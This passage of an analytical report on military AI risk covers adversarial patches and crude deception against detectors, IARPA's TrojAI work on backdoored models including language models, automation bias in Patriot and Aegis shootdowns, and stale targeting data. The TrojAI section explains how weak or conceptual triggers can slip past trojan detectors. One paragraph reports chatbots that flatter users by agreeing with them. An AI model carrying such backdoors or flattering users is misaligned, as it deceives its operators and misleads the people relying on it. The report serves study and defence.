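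The desert trial is better evidence for their view. The team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the vehicle and along its route. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, which favored Red. When they added the patches digitally to the models' image collections, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet they could cause a model to detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

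A vehicle can still be recognizable when the pattern on it has blurred away, which helps Blue. Distance alone does not defeat a patch, because a longer lens would make the pattern clear again. The researchers therefore advised Blue to use models that recognize targets at the smallest possible size, or to run several models at different scales. For surveillance from hundreds of kilometers away, they estimated that Red would need patches at least the size of a football field, which is too large for mobile vehicles.

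They added a calculation. If a patch on a moving vehicle works in a share s of video frames and the camera records r frames a second, the average wait for a correct detection is

1 / (r(1 − s)).

If the patch makes the detector miss the vehicle in 99% of frames (s = 99%), then at 30 frames a second Blue detects it about every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. The researchers acknowledged in a note that the formula assumes misses in different frames are independent. Neighboring frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so real misses probably come in long runs. The detector would still find the vehicle for 36 seconds in an hour, but if those seconds all fall together, Blue may not learn about it until it has reached cover.

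For radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots, on top of vehicles. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both finding and naming vehicles, fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after retraining on images with reflectors. Reflectors also attract attention, because a bright spot in a radar image is usually something man-made. Transmitters that insert false information into radar images might hide a vehicle better, but the researchers did not count them as a weakness of AI because the transmitters would also deceive human analysts.

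In RAND's speech test, a model that identifies speakers was right about 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. Engineered noise too faint to hear cut that to 70%, but cruder attacks did more damage, with ordinary static cutting it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the engineered attack was designed to defeat transcription software. When the RAND team fed it directly into such software, it could succeed every time, but it stopped working once they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. The team noted that the inventors of a newer attack reported success rates of 70–100% through the air, though typically in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. The team thought attacks on speech systems might soon matter in practice.

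Red would also have to deceive all three sensors at once, and a printed patch does not affect radar. The team warned Blue against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote, because one unusual case can confuse two of them. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

Several later authors lean toward the same view. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find ordinary cyberattacks on the AI easier than mathematical attacks. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that the vulnerabilities of military AI are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are greater once forces depend on it.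 A patterned sweater that hid its wearer from detectors became a popular example of the danger, but Dakota Digital Academy notes that the sweater generally fails outside a controlled setting.

### Why a cardboard box can work where a patch fails

DARPA's Squad X program built a detector to warn infantry of approaching people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* how a group of Marines defeated it. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to touch the system's robot without being noticed. Business Insider reports that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. The detector missed all eight Marines, including two who somersaulted for 300 meters, two who approached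 under a cardboard box, and one who held fir branches in front of him.

An engineered patch adds a precise signal tuned to one model's parameters, and blur or a change of scale destroys that signal. A cardboard box hides the features the model uses to detect people, such as legs, gait and an upright outline. Because this method doesn't depend on fine detail, it should work at any distance, and it doesn't require a copy of the model. But the Marines knew that the training data consisted of people walking, because they had supplied it, and they used that knowledge to create a distribution shift on purpose.

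The trial supports one point made by RAND researchers, that cheap, simple methods of deception often work better than engineered ones. Losing track of a missile launcher is equally serious for a commander whether an engineered patch or a simpler trick hid it, so a low risk from engineered patches does not mean a low risk from deception.

Crude tricks are obvious to people only when someone is watching. Anyone watching a street would notice a box shuffling across it, but in RAND's scenario people look only at what the AI has flagged. A hidden object produces no alert, so nobody sees the box. Zhang and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Once Blue discovers a trick, it can often retrain the model against it easily and send out new software within hours, but the discovery depends on spot checks, statistical alarms and luck. Regular human checks of footage in which the AI found nothing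 would therefore be worthwhile, even for a force that never meets an engineered patch.

The Marines' trial is weak evidence about how often detectors fail. It was one game with eight people, and the account comes from a DARPA official, Phil Root, as reported in Scharre's book. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on far more varied footage might well spot a man behind a fir branch.

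### GARD and SABER

DARPA began work on defenses before RAND published its doubts. It launched the program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because existing defenses each worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes the program's aims as developing a theory of why models are vulnerable and building defenses that work against broad categories of attack. The program has mostly published research tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers try defenses against known attacks and vary the scenario to see whether the results repeat. The program also released a dataset of physical patches for studying attacks in the physical world.

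Turek announced in March 2024 that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. DefenseScoop reported that the program was then winding down, with $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025. The phrase "state-of-the-art" compares GARD's defenses with others, and Turek gave no figures for how any of GARD's defenses performed on a military system in the field.

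DARPA acknowledged that nobody had such figures when it announced its next program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The agency explained that most earlier demonstrations had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This weakens the case made in the alarming papers, but it also means that DARPA did not consider RAND's reassurance settled.

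SABER's program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the software that delivers images to the model. After four months of planning, SABER's teams are to spend nine months testing uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors, including color cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and color and thermal cameras on the drone. The organizers will also give attackers different amounts of information about the target, in effect repeating RAND's experiment on attackers' knowledge with real machines.

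*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. SABER is a two-year program and was still awarding contracts then, so it will probably run into 2027 at least.

### TrojAI and the hidden trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor does the difficult work before the model reaches the field and can choose a trigger that is easy to see, so RAND's objections about distance and angle do not apply. IARPA's TrojAI program began studying backdoors in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), covers models that classify images, detect objects, process language, screen network traffic and play simple games. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared sets of clean and infected models,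 and competing teams wrote software to tell them apart.

The teams converged on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the hidden behavior. It worked better as models grew, but needed much more computation.

In a round on language models, the best entries from four teams perfectly separated clean models from infected ones. But infected models were included in that round's test set only if they responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, detectors lost only a little accuracy on weak triggers.

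Weak triggers matter because an attacker may have many chances. A trigger that works one time in five will work at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That is enough for a saboteur who only wants a system to fail at some point. The same trigger would almost never get a vehicle past ten cameras unseen, because it would have to fool all ten.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that clean models pick up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. These set off false alarms in detectors, and an enemy who finds one can exploit it without altering the training data. Detectors adapted poorly from one kind of AI to another, and teams had to retune them for each round. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it was gone.

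The summary of the final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods for them obsolete, which seems to conflict with the four perfect scores. Much of the difference arises because the test models had short, fixed text triggers, whereas a determined attacker could use an idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. The program also covered only models with up to seven billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading systems. All of its evidence comes from models the testers infected themselves, so it cannot show how common trojans are in the models that armed forces buy, or whether the detectors would find one there.

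### What would settle the dispute

A decisive trial would test crude and engineered tricks on the same fielded system, with the same time and money for each. The attackers would know only what an enemy could plausibly learn, which may be a great deal if the system is built on a public model whose parameters anyone can download. Analysts would review the output as they do in ordinary work, and the trial would include decoys. The organizers would also count whole missions, so a vehicle that reached its destination unseen would be a success for Red, whatever share of video frames the model got right. SABER's plan has some of these features, including varied access and several sensors, and publishing even partial results would improve on the present evidence.

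Poisoning needs a different test because the model is compromised before any exercise starts. A separate team could plant unreliable triggers in a few models, send them through normal purchasing and acceptance, and see whether anyone finds them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) called strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many adversarial attacks, and such a test would show how much gets past it.

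Both kinds of trial need control runs without any deception. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office based on five scenarios, points out that attacks are hard to tell from ordinary malfunctions, which could lead governments to blame each other for a fault. If a detector misses one vehicle in five without enemy interference, a missed vehicle in a crisis is weak evidence of an attack, and without control runs nobody knows that rate.

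## Failures when operators rely too much on automation

People can stop many of a machine's errors before they do harm by checking its output, but they often accept the output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The best-documented military example involves the US Army's Patriot air-defense system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

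A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and a group of launchers. Its computer follows each object, or track, that the radar detects and classifies it using rules that engineers wrote. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

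The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

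The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery would not have launched if the Tornado had answered its query. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded signals automatically. The coalition used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission, although ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start. The most likely cause of the missing replies was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes,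 which the board counted as another contributory factor. Those codes would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

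The board's most important finding about automation was that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a milder conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that officials blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but judged the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

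### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air and missile defense, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

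On April 2, 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command center, which designated it as a missile on its own system. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading toward it. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command center ordered two launches, and Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, was killed.

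Central Command's summary did not explain how experienced operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley's explanation is that the radar showed a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker and detected the F/A-18.

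The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, there was an extra human step, but the person who took it did not realize that it amounted to approval, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The agreement between batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. The chance that both show one is one in a million if their errors are independent, but still close to one in 1,000 if the same interference affects both radars. In that case, the second report adds almost no evidence. Two AI detectors trained on the same images could mislead an operator in the same way.

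Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would take no disciplinary action.

### What the British and American inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. Its task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published only a summary. It judged the missile defense a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth.

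The task force and the British board both identified IFF failures, batteries cut off from the wider air picture, and training that taught crews to trust the software. The British board traced the IFF failure mainly to one aircraft's transponder and the codes missing from one battery. The task force found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in general, including in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is weak evidence that a track is hostile, so the crew's reasoning looks worse in hindsight.

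The task force also saw a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war. Its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights for each missile, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If Patriot had mistaken just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, against nine real ones. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

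The two bodies made different recommendations partly because they could influence different things. The British board and the commander who reviewed its work recommended research into how Tornado transponders fail, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, an IFF check after takeoff, and closer coordination of airspace. Their published recommendations include no specific change to Patriot's software, although they asked British liaison officers to follow up on American action. The task force recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing data better between air-defense systems, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

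That last recommendation is hard to carry out. The task force expected future wars to be more demanding, with Patriot engaging missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have more decisions to make and less time for each. The task force's summary does not explain how they could exercise more control in those conditions. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines an earlier stage, the Army's acquisition of the software, and a later section covers its argument.

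### Why crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the problem to the 1970s. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

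Ballistic missiles changed the Army's view of automation. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they could not manage those engagements quickly enough by hand. Hawley believes the Army's pride in the result made it complacent. The Army paid too little attention to reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, though these were anecdotal. It also gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers.

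In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about such failures. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The public version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), appeared after the shootdowns, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely the original draft anticipated them. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error automation will cause, and admits they are poor at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

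Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, and that automation makes this harder because it leaves them with less to do and more indicators to monitor. When something does go wrong, operators who have only been watching are slower to notice it and need time to work out what is happening. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to do both.

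More drills do not necessarily help. Army investigators criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. A crew that has practiced only the standard sequence may carry it out correctly against a friendly aircraft. Hawley wanted instructors to give crews difficult, ambiguous cases so they would learn when to doubt the computer, but he acknowledged that the extreme situations in which human judgment matters most are hard to simulate.

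The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of launch decisions, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they mastered it. Similar errors occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as scripted. Hawley relies mostly on his long experience inside the program and does not give error rates.

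### Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the air-defense system on many US Navy warships, can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compared the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy expected several qualified sailors to help identify each track, even when Aegis was operating automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

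The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Researchers call the rejection of correct machine advice "algorithm aversion," the opposite of automation bias.

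Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concluded that an organization's habits can push its people toward either error and that neither approach is safe in itself. This is a reasonable reading of the cases, but a few accidents cannot show which approach causes fewer deaths. A ship fighting at close range and a missile battery in the desert also face different pressures. Even the skeptical Navy manual instructed sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct IFF reply.

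On December 22, 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both airmen ejected and survived.

The Navy released its findings in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat center and did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown they were friendly. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile deactivated before impact. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the battle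 watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. In a summary quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier's group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for sailors speaking up to correct one another. The summary does not mention excessive trust in Aegis. The Gettysburg case therefore adds no clear evidence of automation bias, but it weakens the idea that involving more people is enough to prevent such mistakes. As in the Tornado case, a crew under missile attack took a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, and nobody corrected the mistake in time.

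### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, which accident investigations cannot do because they rarely cover the occasions when an operator catches an error. In one experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They found that automation bias did not rise or fall steadily with experience, and that people with a little knowledge of AI could be overconfident in it.

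*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and identified it from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether participants heard that its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

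In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

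Cadets also paid more attention than matched civilians to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. The civilians changed their answers about equally often at both levels of testing.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but their design cannot confirm it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and public experience with AI grew a great deal in between. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. The civilians' score was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment reduces this problem but may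 not remove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. The number of trials casts doubt on this interpretation. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, about 44% of them with AI advice. Half of those, about 519, were in the easier rounds, and the comparison uses 516 trials. It therefore seems to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% figure is poor evidence of distrust unless the researchers can separate those cases.

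The experiment also left out errors of omission, an important kind of automation bias in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst never looks at a launcher that a detector missed. Following wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado, is an error of commission. Participants always answered before receiving any advice, so they could not make errors of omission. Answering first may also have made them less likely to follow the AI than a crew whose screen already shows a hostile missile.

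Very reliable systems can make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Patriot's crews had good reason to expect it to be right. Operators of a future system that errs once in 10,000 cases may get no practice in disagreeing with it.

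### Staff officers and AI assistants

Most military users of AI read summaries, draft plans and sort reports, often with commercial language models. Their mistakes can be harder to notice than those of people who fire missiles, because a polished summary seldom looks wrong. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, points out that tools that reduce mental effort can also encourage people to hand over their judgment.

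In March 2026 Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* described recent research on overreliance on AI. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton team studying chatbots that tend to agree with their users found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who asks such a tool whether a building is a command post may become more certain without learning anything.

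This research was not done on military staff, so it plausibly applies to them, but this has not been measured. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected its users. A former senior military official thought the speed of deployment might be the reason. He also doubted that the companies had more than one or two people on site to help everyday users understand the tools' limits. It is therefore hard to tell from general research whether staff relied too heavily on Maven before the strike on the school in Minab, which the next section discusses.

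### When human approval is a safeguard

Patriot's history shows why requiring a person to approve each shot makes a weapon safer only if the person's judgment adds something. Supporters of human control often assume that the requirement is enough. Let a be the share of the system's false alarms that a crew approves, and b the share of its correct alarms. A crew that approves everything has a = b = 1, so it changes nothing. A crew that blocks half of all alarms at random has a = b = 0.5, so it saves half of the friendly aircraft but also lets half of the enemy missiles through. Human approval improves the system's judgment only if a is well below b, which requires the crew to know something the computer does not or to weigh the same evidence better.

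The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to contribute to the decision. They relied on the computer's classification and an unanswered query, and they lacked the data links that might have shown them a returning friendly aircraft. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also noted that systems such as Patriot had long required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

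Those who think human control can work argue that training and design can help. CSET's researchers called automation bias "a tractable issue" and recommended qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces, and regular reviews of whether an organization's rules still fit the technology. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output for themselves. A Patriot display could, for example, show which features led to a classification and how long the crew could safely wait before firing. Showing the safe waiting time would be especially valuable, since the British board found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

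Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts more weight on design. The advocacy group argues that a system's brittleness and opacity are not operators' problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. It concludes that the Pentagon should certify weapons before awarding contracts. The Army's later changes to Patriot training show that some improvement is possible after a system is in use. But the standby order, a quick fix to a system already in combat, supports the group's argument, because it added a human step but also gave crews a new way to fire by accident.

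Hawley also criticized the usual practice in weapons development of leaving most testing with real users until the design is nearly finished. He still wanted high levels of automation for some tasks. Operators who insist on checking every track in a large salvo of ballistic missiles could let some missiles through, which he considered the reverse of the error made in 2003.

The drawbacks of very strict control remain largely untested. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley thought ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure to work, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

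## Failures from out-of-date records in AI-assisted targeting

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school day. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school was on the American target list as a military facility. The staff who chose the targets had days to decide, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and several kinds of specialist reviewed the list without removing the school.

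The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most public information about its findings comes from officials who worked on it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News. Bloomberg's reconstruction, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, ran in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. The officials could share only some of what they knew, and outsiders cannot check their account against the report. Commercial satellite images of the site are firmer evidence because anyone can buy and examine them.

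The death toll is less certain. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not safely speak with witnesses or families because Iran had shut down the internet, and this limited its ability to verify the toll.

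### From compound to school

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, then a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. A 2018 image shows play markings on the ground and painted walls beside a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website.

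According to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool for intelligence notes. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

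Senator Tim Kaine asked the defense secretary in July 2026 what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, what procedure then leads to a review, and why the site stayed on the list (Kaine 2026). The first two questions matter more for preventing another such strike. One analyst had already done the difficult part by spotting the change, but the observation did not reach anyone able and obliged to correct the record.

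The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. GAO reported in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and for the no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack. A wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and presumably also keep it off the no-strike list.

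Out-of-date targeting records are a familiar problem. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update their records on several thousand targets, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

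CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to old records that needed rechecking, but that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites two sources who attributed the approvals to "expediency" and believed the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

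Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's report. Analysts had updated their records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the enemy, since a missile launcher may move within a day and leave a strike to hit empty ground, whereas a building stays in place. But people can put a building to a new use while its coordinates remain correct, so a strike on an old headquarters may hit whoever has moved in.

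A simple calculation shows why commanders might have felt safe. Suppose that one military site in 500 passes to civilian use each year. The chance that a record is still right after t years is

(1 − 1/500)ᵗ,

which is 98% after ten years. Anyone who checks a single ten-year-old record will usually find nothing wrong. On a list of 1,000 such records, however, about 20 will be wrong. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies at any low rate. An alert based only on age would also be needless 98 times in 100, and officers in a hurry soon learn to override an alert like that. A new photograph would tell them much more, at the price of some time for each target.

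### More than 1,000 targets in a day

According to CSIS, the pace of the first day was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time to settle the target list. Staff had to assess and approve the targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

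Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Maven would have freed time for analysis if commanders had kept the number of targets the same, but they used the time to strike more targets. A hypothetical group of 20 reviewers working three 12-hour days would have 720 hours in all. They could spend more than seven hours on each of 100 targets, but only 43 minutes on each of 1,000, and imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders would have to share that time.

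Smaller teams also mean fewer people see each file. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measured only speed and output. A cell of 2,000 is more likely to include somebody who remembers that a site has changed.

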